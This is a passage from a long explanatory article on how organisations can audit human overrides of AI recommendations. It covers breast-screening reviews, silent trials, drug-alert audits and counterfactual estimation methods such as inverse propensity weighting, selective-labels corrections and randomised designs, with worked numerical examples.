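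An interval cancer doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake, because the tumour may have grown since the mammogram, so staff go back to the old images. The NHS guidance *Breast screening*, updated in 2024, requires at least two reviewers to examine the earlier mammograms independently and write down anything abnormal before seeing the ones taken at diagnosis. They then check whether what they noticed was in the same place as the cancer. About 80 per cent of interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, 13 per cent leave signs so subtle that most readers would miss them, and 7 per cent leave signs that most readers would catch.

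The share of cancers that screening is said to find depends on which later cancers count as misses. For every 1,000 women screened, readers find about 9 cancers, and about 3 more appear before the next round. If all 3 count as misses, screening finds 75 per cent of cancers. The figure rises to 94 per cent if only those with some visible sign count, and to 98 per cent if only the obvious ones do.

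The order of the review is meant to limit hindsight bias, the tendency to think that something was easier to foresee than it was. It can't remove the bias, because the reviewers know that every woman whose mammograms they are checking developed cancer, whereas the original reader knew that about 99 in 100 of hers would not have it. Under the guidance, reviewers should be lenient when they disagree or when a sign seems obvious only in retrospect. Even so, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* mentions a national survey in which screening units differed in how they classified these cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in Switzerland judged 37 of 119 interval cancers, or 31 per cent, to be potentially missed, against 20 per cent in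 England. Some of that difference may come from the reviewers rather than the screening. A service could measure the bias by slipping in old mammograms from women who stayed well and counting how many the reviewers call suspicious.

Researchers have begun to run AI systems on old screening images, but the results are easy to overinterpret. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, about 45 per cent of interval cancers in Norwegian data had received the AI's highest risk score at the earlier screening. This doesn't show that the AI would have caught nearly half of them, because many women without cancer may receive the same score. If the AI gave that score to 100 of every 1,000 women, roughly 94 of those 100 would have no cancer diagnosed at that screening or before the next one. A review that looks only at women who developed cancer leaves those 94 out.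 A high score may also refer to the wrong part of the breast. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had radiologists check whether the AI had located the cancer correctly.

Interval-cancer review also leaves out some missed cancers. If readers miss a slow-growing tumour and find it at the next round, the detection counts as a success for that round. The review can establish that a cancer was visible, but not whether the woman would have lived longer with earlier treatment.

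### Two readers for every mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. If only one wants to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a small group decides, a step called arbitration or consensus. This gives the service a record of disagreements, with both opinions written down before anyone knows the outcome.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway. Of the cancers that screening found, 23 per cent had looked suspicious to only one of the two readers. In those cases, following the other reader's opinion would have done harm, because the cancer would have been missed.

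The Norwegian records also include 30,242 mammograms that at least one reader thought suspicious but that the readers dismissed after discussion. In the next two years, 3.9 in every 1,000 of the women dismissed this way had an interval cancer, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 women whose mammograms had looked normal to both readers. At least 1.3 per cent of the dismissed women were diagnosed with cancer either in that interval or at the next screening, compared with 15 per cent of the women whom the service recalled. The consensus meetings therefore sorted the cases quite well, but a dismissed alarm still indicated a higher risk of cancer, and Martiniussen and colleagues suggest following such women more closely.

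A second opinion is a better check when it is independent of the first. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared English screening centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with blinded centres, where she couldn't. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 39 per cent of cases if she didn't know this and in 33 per cent if she did. Some women at unblinded centres therefore went straight to further tests when an independent second opinion would have sent their case to arbitration. Blinded centres recalled slightly fewer women overall, with no clear difference in cancers found. Blinding can't explain all of the difference in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women at blinded centres, and the centres may have differed in other ways. An overseer who sees an AI's answer before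 forming her own is in the same position as the unblinded second reader.

### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with doctors overriding software warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the prescribing software may warn her that the patient is allergic to it, that it reacts badly with another drug, or that the dose is too high. She can change the prescription or override the warning, often after giving a reason.

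Pharmacists or doctors audit these overrides by reading the records of a sample of patients, usually against criteria fixed in advance. Suppose the software warns that a patient is allergic to antibiotic A, and the doctor prescribes it anyway. The override was justified if the "allergy" in the record was an upset stomach and the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. It was unjustified if he once had a severe reaction and antibiotic B would have worked as well. Often two reviewers judge each case separately and a third resolves any disagreement.

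This is strategy grading in Fok and Weld's sense, since the reviewers ask what the doctor could have known. Outcomes alone would be a poor guide. If a drug combination harms one patient in 100, 99 of 100 overrides will end well, including those where a safer drug was available. But the reviewers' verdict depends on how good their criteria are, and they still don't observe how the patient would have done on the other drug.

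An audit that covers only overrides also leaves out the warnings that doctors obeyed, so it misses any patient who got a weaker antibiotic because of a false allergy record. To learn whether doctors rely on the software appropriately, auditors would have to sample both overridden and obeyed warnings.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, compared what happens with and without an AI, which none of these methods does. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists in this group spot suspicious areas.

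An earlier analysis found that radiologists in the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44 per cent less reading work, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. More detected cancers could be good news, or they could include tumours that would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers are a better test, because they are the ones that screening failed to prevent from surfacing. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

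| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI procedure no worse if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI saved a lot of work without letting more cancers through, but weak evidence that it prevented any interval cancers.

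Most of the rise in sensitivity, the more impressive-looking result, comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Even if the AI group had had the same interval-cancer rate as the other group, these cancers would have brought its sensitivity to about 78 per cent. Radiologists in the AI group found roughly 74 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. The next screening might have found many of the other additional cancers in time.

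Random assignment shows how the untaken option would have turned out for a whole group, but not for an individual woman. The two groups were alike at the start, so each group's results indicate what would have happened to the other group under the same procedure. But the comparison is between two complete procedures. Radiologists in the AI group could disagree with the AI, and the totals aren't enough to determine whether they were right to.

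### Silent trials

Some hospitals run an AI in the background and hide its output from clinicians before letting it influence patients' care. This is the medical form of a shadow run. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" among the names for this practice.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. An AI used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict whether the kidney was obstructed and would need surgery. On held-back images from the original data, its AUC was 0.90, meaning it scored an obstructed kidney higher than an unobstructed one in 90 per cent of pairs. In the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it flagged all 523 kidneys.

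The team suspected that the new patients were younger, or that more of them had trouble with the right kidney, but adjusting for both barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images had been compressed as JPEG files, and many of the new ones hadn't. Saving the new images in the old format raised the AUC to 0.85, and after retraining it was 0.91 in a second silent trial. If the hospital had put the first version into use, clinicians would have seen an alarm for every infant, and some might have permanently stopped trusting the AI.

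A silent trial records both the AI's recommendation and the clinician's decision for every patient, with neither influencing the other. Whether it also shows the outcome of the option not taken depends on the task. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently tested a model that predicted how long children with heart disease would stay. Every stay has a length, so the hospital could compare the predictions for its 1,052 admissions with the actual lengths of stay.

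In the kidney study, by contrast, Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so they were partly measuring how well the AI predicted the surgeons' decisions. If a surgeon operated on a child who would have recovered anyway, the AI was counted as correct if it had predicted an obstruction. The problem would be worse with a choice between two antibiotics, because whenever the doctor and the AI disagreed, the patient would get the doctor's drug and the AI's choice would go untested.

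A silent trial also can't show what clinicians would do with the advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, for example, that silent use of an AI that reads tissue samples can show a hospital how accurate and reliable the system is, but not directly whether it saves time.

### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

Once an AI is in use, a hospital can ask an expert to review the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. The largest such audit was part of LungIMPACT, a British trial of AI for chest X-rays. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports 26,505 expert reviews, covering 94 per cent of all disagreements. The researchers treated the expert's verdict as the truth. They also found that some patients were later diagnosed with cancer after the original reader had dismissed the AI's finding, but on review they identified only a few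 definite errors by the reader. The expert reviews alone would have made those dismissals look safe.

Smaller audits mostly favour the radiologists. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, and the reviewing radiologist agreed with the report in all but two of these. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which covered children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76.

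Both results probably overstate how well human readers do against the AI. A reviewer who compares a colleague's report with a machine's output may favour the colleague, as unblinded second readers do, and two radiologists trained in the same way may overlook the same nodule. In the fracture study, a case counted only if at least five radiologists agreed with one another against the AI, so a single radiologist who overrides the AI on a hunch can't assume that she would be right 88 per cent of the time.

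A physical test doesn't rely on opinion, but someone has to choose who gets it. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* compared the AI's extra findings with CT scans in 11 cases, chosen partly because a scan was available. Doctors order scans for patients they are worried about, so we can infer little about the other cases from those 11.

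The ScreenTrustMRI trial in Sweden has the best design for checking the option not taken. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how researchers approached women whose mammograms the radiologists had cleared but whose AI score was in the top 6.9 per cent. Those who agreed to take part were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan or not. In these cases the radiologists had overruled the AI, and because the scans were assigned at random, the results meet the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's correction, at least for women willing to join. The group without MRI shows what happens to such women when nobody acts on the high AI score. The trial has no matching check on women whom the AI scored low and the radiologists recalled, but the recall itself provides one.

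### Do clinicians change their decisions after an audit?

Finding errors helps only if people act on them. The 2026 edition of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback* combines 292 randomised trials in which health professionals were shown how their practice compared with a standard. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. The average improvement, with larger trials given more weight, was 6.2 points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had been making the recommended choice in 600 of 1,000 cases, feedback would raise that to about 627 cases based on the median, or 662 based on the weighted average.

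Feedback seemed to work better when people saw their own results instead of their team's, when it compared them with the best performers, when a respected colleague delivered it, and when it came with a plan of action. Comparing people with the average of all colleagues made no clear difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers because an earlier edition had found the opposite. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them.

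Screening readers in England receive much of what the review recommends. They discuss their personal recall and detection rates at a yearly appraisal and must take part in reviews of interval cancers. The NHS guidance says that studying missed cancers has improved readers' skills, though it cites no trial.

The Cochrane figures may not apply to someone overseeing AI. Most of the trials dealt with prescribing or ordering tests, where the feedback is in effect "you followed the guideline in 60 per cent of cases" and clinicians can improve by following it more often. If an overseer learns that 12 of her last 40 overrides were wrong, overriding less often would also mean losing some of the 28 that were right, so she needs to know what the 12 had in common.

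## What can be recovered from records of chosen outcomes?

Audits and trials collect new evidence, but many organisations have only a log of past cases that records the details of each case, the AI's recommendation, the decision, and the outcome of the chosen option. Statisticians can sometimes use such a log to estimate how a different way of deciding would have turned out.

Bail records are the usual example of selective labels, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them, or 20 per cent of those released, reoffend. The other 300 would probably have reoffended at a higher rate, because the judges detained them for looking risky. An algorithm trained on these records learns only about people whom a judge already thought safe.

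### Reweighting ten cases

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients would recover if doctors always took the AI's drug when they disagreed with it. The recovery rate among patients who got that drug may mislead, because doctors may accept the AI's advice mostly for mild cases. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to outcomes that the log was less likely to contain:

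*estimated recovery rate = total of (1 ÷ propensity) over the patients who got the drug and recovered ÷ number of patients in the log*

EXP3 applies the same correction to losses instead of recoveries. A patient who would recover on the AI's drug receives it with probability *p*, the propensity, and then adds 1/*p* to the total, so each such patient adds 1 on average. The total therefore equals, on average, the number of patients who would recover if everyone got the drug.

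The table applies the formula to ten disagreement cases. Doctors accept the AI's drug with probability 0.8 for mild illness and 0.4 for severe illness.

| Case | Illness | Drug given | Recovered? | Adds to the AI's total | Adds to the doctors' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Mild | AI's | Yes | 1.25 each | 0 |
| 5 | Mild | Doctor's | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | Severe | AI's | Yes | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7 | Severe | AI's | No | 0 | 0 |
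| 8 | Severe | Doctor's | Yes | 0 | 1.67 |
| 9–10 | Severe | Doctor's | No | 0 | 0 |

The raw recovery rates are 83 per cent for the AI's drugs (five of six patients) and 50 per cent for the doctors' (two of four). The weighted totals are 7.5 and 6.67 out of ten, or 75 and 67 per cent, so most of the AI's apparent lead came from its drugs going to patients with milder illness.

Ten cases are far too few in practice. If patient 5 had stayed ill, the doctors' estimate would have fallen from 67 to 17 per cent. Analysts often cap the weights to limit such swings, although this introduces some bias. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a cap of 10. They also had to estimate the propensities from the log, as most analysts do when people made the decisions.

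### Adding a prediction

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts each patient's chance of recovery. It starts with the model's prediction for every patient, then uses the observed outcomes to correct it:

*patient's contribution = prediction + (outcome − prediction) ÷ propensity if the patient got the drug, or the prediction alone if not*

Suppose a crude model predicts an 80 per cent chance of recovery on the AI's drug for every patient, however ill. The ten predictions add up to 8. Patients 1 to 4 did better than predicted and add 0.25 each, patient 6 adds 0.5, and patient 7 subtracts 2. The total is 7.5 out of 10, so the estimate is again 75 per cent, even though the model was wrong.

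Suppose the model is right, predicting 100 per cent for mild illness and 50 per cent for severe illness, but the analyst has the propensities wrong. The mild patients need no correction, and the corrections for patients 6 and 7 cancel each other, whatever propensity the two share, so the estimate is still 75 per cent. In large samples, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the propensities are right. Its estimates also tend to vary less, because it divides prediction errors, rather than whole outcomes, by the propensity.

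### Reasons that aren't in the log

Both methods depend on two conditions. The first, called overlap, is that every option had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case. The second is that there are no hidden confounders, which are factors missing from the log that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

Overseers often break the first condition. If doctors always override the AI for patients with kidney disease, the log contains no outcomes from following the AI for those patients, so there is nothing to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the cases people find easiest to decide are often missing from the evidence. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so a court may have no record of how such defendants behave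 when released.

The second condition is harder to meet, because an overseer is useful largely when she knows something the AI doesn't. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example that fits the two antibiotics. Suppose half of all patients gain 2 points of health from drug B and nothing from drug A, while the other half gain 1 point from A and nothing from B. The doctor can usually tell at the bedside which kind of patient she has, and picks the right drug 80 per cent of the time, but nobody records what she noticed.

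Her patients gain 1.2 points on average. Giving everyone B would reduce that to 1.0, because half of all patients gain nothing from B. But in the log, she used each drug half the time, and the patients who got B gained 1.6 points on average, so an analyst who reweights the log will conclude that giving everyone B would be better than leaving the choice to her. The estimate for B would have been exactly right if she had chosen by tossing a coin. In this example, the better her reasons for overriding, the more the estimate overstates what a fixed rule could achieve without her.

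A larger log won't help, because every row lacks the outcome of the option that wasn't chosen. The doubly robust method won't help either, because it also needs the second condition.

### Lenient and strict judges

One way round hidden reasons is to compare people who decide differently. If a court assigns cases at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in ways that nobody records. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use this in a method called contraction:

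1. Take the defendants released by the most lenient judge.
2. Let the algorithm rank them by risk, and remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
3. Compare the number of reoffenders left with the number among the stricter judge's releases.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each decide 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 20 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 13 reoffend. The algorithm selects 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 70 released. If 9 of the people it detains had reoffended, 11 reoffenders remain among the 70, so the algorithm does better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

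The comparison can't test a policy of releasing more than 90 people. It also assumes that the algorithm would detain the ten people the lenient judge detained. If the algorithm would have released some of them, nobody knows how those people would have behaved.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, which changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to 7 extra reoffenders, a rate of 35 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that this ratio gives the reoffending rate for all defendants under a further condition, which is met, for instance, if the judges differ in leniency by the same amount whatever the defendant's hidden risk.

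The example does not meet that condition. Of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge detained ten and saw 20 of the others reoffend. Releasing those ten as well could add at most ten reoffenders, so the rate if everyone were released must lie between 20 and 30 per cent, and 35 is impossible. The extra people she released were riskier than average. Chen and colleagues think the condition often fails in practice, and recommend reporting such bounds instead of a single figure.

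Judges can differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful liable, and another finds 330 and 180. The first judge looks stricter because she finds 590 people liable in total, compared with 510 for the second. If the judges differed only in strictness, her 80 extra findings would have to include 240 extra negligent people, an impossible success rate of 300 per cent.

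A hospital could try the same comparison with doctors who differ in how often they accept the AI's advice, if the rota assigns patients to them roughly at random. But the result would be misleading if the doctors who accept more advice are also better at spotting the AI's errors, or give better care after choosing the drug.

Bounds can still support a firm conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan's study of bail decisions in New York City estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

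### Borrowing from experts or from an irrelevant detail

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some missing outcomes with the experts' predictions. They train a model to predict the chance that an expert would choose the action that reveals the outcome. When that chance is below 5 per cent, experts nearly always agree, so the method assumes that they are right. It then reweights the remaining cases as usual.

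The researchers tried this on calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, involving 47,305 children. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the data show whether an investigated child was placed outside the home within two years. The method barely changed measured accuracy, probably because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. It helped much more with partly artificial data, but the researchers had built those data so that confident dismissals were correct.

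The method would not detect under-reliance shared by everyone overseeing an AI. If every doctor overrides the AI for patients with kidney disease, the method would treat the AI as wrong about those patients, much like the hiring manager who assumes that everyone she rejected would have failed.

Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback*, use a shadow variable instead. This is a recorded detail that is related to the outcome but plays no part in the decision once the outcome and the other details are taken into account. In their loan data, it is the applicant's number of social connections. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from people with many connections and 1,000 from people with few:

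| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many connections | 720 | 40 | 240 |
| Few connections | 480 | 160 | 360 |

Let *a* be the chance that the lender approves someone who would repay, and *b* the chance that it approves someone who would default. If the lender ignores connections, both chances are the same in the two rows, so

*720/a + 40/b = 1,000 and 480/a + 160/b = 1,000*

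The only solution is *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, so 900 people in the first row and 600 in the second would have repaid, including 300 of the 600 whom the lender refused. If the lender did consider connections, the two rows would have different values of *a* and *b*, and the answer would be wrong.

In one of Chu and colleagues' simulations with a hidden confounder, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was 1.7 percentage points too high with both 1,000 and 2,000 records, while their own method had almost no bias. They also applied their method to data on 42,777 customers of a lending company. It seemed to produce the best lending rule, but this is weak evidence because they scored all the rules with their own estimator.

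### Deciding who should handle the next case

A log can also help an organisation decide which future cases to give to people and which to an algorithm. Gao and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to learn this from partial feedback. Their system has two parts: an algorithm that chooses an option, and a router that sends each case to the algorithm or to a person. It looks for the combination that maximises the total, over all logged cases, of

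*chance of using a person × (reward − cost of the person's time) + chance of using the algorithm × (algorithm's chance of the logged option ÷ person's chance of it) × reward*

The first part uses the rewards that people actually earned. The second reweights them to estimate what the algorithm would have earned.

The researchers trained the two parts either in sequence or together. Joint training lets the algorithm focus on cases people find hard. Another version also chose which person should get each case. The table shows the total reward in some of the tests.

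| Test | People alone | Algorithm alone | Trained in sequence | Trained together | Also choosing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, simulated people | 341 | 376 | 379 | 423 | 425 |
| Images, 18 real workers | 54 | 67 | 77 | 79 | – |
| Sentences, 5 real workers, no cost | 250 | 231 | 232 | 250 | 270 |
| Sentences, cost of 0.3 per human decision | 160 | 231 | 231 | 230 | 230 |

In the third row, the last version was right on about 90 per cent of the 300 sentences and sent none to the least accurate worker. But the best worker was right 93 per cent of the time, so giving that worker every sentence might have done as well. Once human decisions cost 0.3 each, the systems sent nearly everything to the algorithm. Teamwork also helped less when the algorithm was better. In the 18-worker test, the gain from adding people to the algorithm fell from about 13 points to 9 when the neural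 network was larger.

These results assume that no hidden confounder affected the choices. Gao and Yin drop that assumption. They let the analyst set a limit, Γ, on how far hidden information could have changed the odds of each choice, then assume the worst case within that limit. In the two-drug example, the odds estimated from the log are even. With Γ = 4, the true chance of a particular patient being given drug B could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The lowest value for "always give B" that fits the log is then 1.0 point, below the doctor's 1.2, so the system leaves the patients with her.

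Gao and Yin tested the method with simulated decision-makers in lending and stroke treatment, and with real people's labels after deleting some records to create hidden confounding. It did best when Γ matched the true strength of the hidden information. Setting Γ too high made the system more cautious but still brought some improvement. Γ is hard to choose in practice because the data don't include an overseer's unrecorded reasons. Gao and Yin also show that when people use hidden information well enough, even the best algorithm trained on the log can't replace them.

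### Randomising who sees the advice

An organisation can rely on fewer assumptions if it randomises something. It could choose at random whether the overseer sees the AI's recommendation and still leave every decision to her. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in 948 of 1,891 hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that such a trial reveals whether the advice reduces errors, even though many outcomes are missing. Suppose it gives these results:

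| Per 1,000 hearings | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, behaved | 600 | 610 |
| Released without cash bail, offended | 160 | 140 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 240 | 250 |

Hearings were randomly assigned to have advice or not, so about the same number of people in each column would behave if released without cash bail. With advice, the judge released ten more of these people, so ten fewer got cash bail needlessly. She also released 20 fewer people who went on to offend, so errors fell by 30. They fell from 310 to 280 if 750 people in each column would have behaved, and from 360 to 330 if 800 would have. We can therefore calculate the change in errors from the trial, but not the error rate with or without advice.

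In the actual trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm in 76 per cent of hearings when she saw its recommendation and in 70 per cent when she didn't. The recommendation made no statistically clear difference to her errors. These data are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues use them to illustrate the method.

No one let the algorithm decide alone, so we can only put bounds on its performance. In the 284 cases where the judge saw no advice and disagreed with the algorithm, she released 195 people and imposed cash bail on the other 89. Suppose 160 of the 195 behaved. The algorithm would have been wrong about those 160 and the judge about the other 35, so it would have made 125 more errors than she did. Even if it was right about all 89 people given cash bail, it would still have made 36 more errors across the 284 cases. Using a refined version of this argument, Ben-Michael and colleagues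 conclude that the algorithm alone would impose needless cash bail more often than the judge. For new violent crime, it would also make more errors in total if both kinds of error count equally.

For the two antibiotics, a hospital could run a trial comparing recovery rates with and without advice. Suppose the advice raises recoveries by 1 percentage point and changes the drug for 5 patients in 100. If it never pushes a doctor away from the AI's choice, the patients whose drug changed became 20 percentage points more likely to recover, on average. But the trial gives no evidence about how the AI's drug would have worked for patients whose doctor overrides the advice, because they would get the doctor's own drug with or without it.

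The overseer may also change as she gets used to the AI. Suppose the advice brings 2 more correct decisions per 100 when she first sees it, but 4 fewer once she sees it in every case and stops thinking for herself. If the effect changes linearly with the share of recent cases with advice, a trial that shows advice in half of cases will measure a loss of 1, when full use would bring a loss of 4. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

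One proposed design randomises people instead of cases. Some overseers always have the AI's advice, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it shows whether using it has reduced their skill. The design needs many overseers, since a trial with five periods already has ten different schedules, and its estimates are less precise than those from randomising cases.

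### Candidates about whom little is known

Better statistics can't supply evidence about a kind of case that nobody has tried. *Hiring as Exploration*, a 2020 paper by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, addresses this problem using recruitment records from a large American company. Recruiters chose which applicants to interview, so the records don't show whether the company would have hired the others if it had interviewed them.

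Li and colleagues compared two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and the other added a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does. Suppose the company has hired 12 per cent of 1,000 interviewees with a common background and 10 per cent of 20 with a rare one. The first algorithm would choose applicants with the common background. The second, with a bonus of two standard errors, would choose those with the rare background until the company had interviewed about 220 people with that background, if it kept hiring 10 per cent of them.

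Li and colleagues estimated that both algorithms chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The first picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the second made the selection more diverse. To estimate how uninterviewed applicants would have done, they used inverse propensity weighting and differences in leniency between recruiters, among other methods.

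The exploring algorithm had to learn from old records, so it could update its estimates only with applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. In live use, it could have gathered the missing evidence by choosing whom to interview. It also measured success by whether the company decided to hire the applicant, so if interviewers undervalued some applicants, the algorithm would have learned to do the same.

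## How could an oversight process record the missing outcomes?

An organisation that plans ahead can collect evidence that can't be recovered from old logs. It can record the overseer's own view before she sees the AI's, record how likely each option was to be chosen, and check some of the options that weren't. Researchers and hospitals have tried most of these steps separately. The idea that combining them would help is an inference from those results, and there is no direct evidence yet that it would lead overseers to rely on AI more appropriately.

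### One log entry

The table shows how a hospital might log Monday's patient, for whom the doctor leaned towards antibiotic A and the AI recommended B.

| Field | Example entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The case as seen | Notes and test results on screen at 10:14 | Judging the decision without hindsight, sorting cases by type, running another AI on the case |
| Overseer's provisional choice | A, 60 per cent sure, 10:16 | Identifying disagreement cases |
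| AI's recommendation and version | B, version 3.2, shown at 10:17 | Comparing the AI with the overseer, one version at a time |
| Final decision and reason | A, "reacted badly to a similar drug" | Separating acceptances from overrides, finding reasons the AI lacked |
| Propensity | Unknown, doctor chose | Reweighting, if a random draw made the choice |
| Outcome and date it arrived | Recovered, day 7 | Scoring the chosen option, comparing cases of the same age |
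| Counterfactual outcome, source and chance of selection | Two reviewers thought B would also have worked; chance of review 0.48 | Comparing both options, correcting for which cases reviewers saw |

The doctor has to enter her own choice before she sees the AI's. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, so a choice the doctor enters afterwards may not be the one she would have made alone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a model's score can anchor the reviewers who check it, and recommends comparing them with reviewers who don't see the score. Experimenters routinely ask for a first answer, but entering one takes time in a busy clinic. The software could ask for it in a random fifth of cases, though the hospital would then learn of only about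 a fifth of the disagreements between doctors and the AI.

The version number matters because developers keep changing their systems. If an old version was right in 150 of 300 disagreements (50 per cent) and its replacement in 80 of 100 (80 per cent), the combined figure is 57.5 per cent, which is wrong for both versions.

Analysts know the propensity exactly only when software makes a random draw. In most entries it will be unknown and they can only estimate it later, so the log should always keep known and estimated propensities separate. The last field should also distinguish between kinds of evidence, because a reviewer's opinion that B would have worked is much weaker evidence than a laboratory result.

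### Five sources of the missing outcome

| Source | Cost | Main bias | Main risk | Impossible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Low once installed | Gives the AI's answer, not the effect of acting on it | Small, since nobody acts on the output | The AI has to act before there is anything to judge |
| Re-running the rejected option in a test environment | Low for software | The copy may differ from the real setting | A badly isolated test may affect real systems | Nobody can copy the case, as with a patient |
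| Random audit | One review or definitive test per case | Small if reviewers check every selected case | The test itself may do harm | No later check can establish the truth |
| Blinded expert panel | Several experts' time | Experts may share the same blind spots | Small | The record is too thin to judge from |
| Random assignment where the options are close | Long follow-up, some worse outcomes | Results cover only the cases included | Some people get the worse option | One option is clearly worse or could do unacceptable harm |

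Hospitals have tested shadow runs in the form of silent trials. These are often sufficient for judging an AI's reading of a scan, but not its choice between two antibiotics, because the outcome of the antibiotic the patient didn't receive is still missing.

Software teams can also run the rejected option on a copy of the system. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compares this isolated testing with shadow runs for upgrades to robot software. Isolated tests caught an average of 24 departures from the rules per round of the experiment, and shadow runs caught 17 more. Isolated tests caught every case in which an upgrade made the software worse at recovering from faults, but they missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. Teams with the resources to run both methods therefore have reason to do so.

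Medicine has also used random audits and expert panels. A panel should see the two options without learning who proposed each, which one the overseer chose or how that choice turned out. Hiding the source may be difficult if the AI writes in a recognisable style.

For a choice of treatment, only random assignment gives real outcomes for both options, though for groups rather than individuals. When an action is irreversible, both options can't be tried on the same case, but random assignment may still be possible. For example, surgeons take part in randomised trials of irreversible operations. But a company can't justify choosing at random whether an agent deletes its only copy of a customer database. It could test the deletion on a duplicate or ask a panel. If it does neither, it has to decide without the evidence.

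### How many cases to audit

Consider a hospital that uses an AI to help read 10,000 scans. The doctor and the AI disagree on 8 per cent of them, or 800, and a definitive test can settle any case. The hospital wants to know how often the AI was right in those disagreements, to within 5 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula is

*number of audits = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²*

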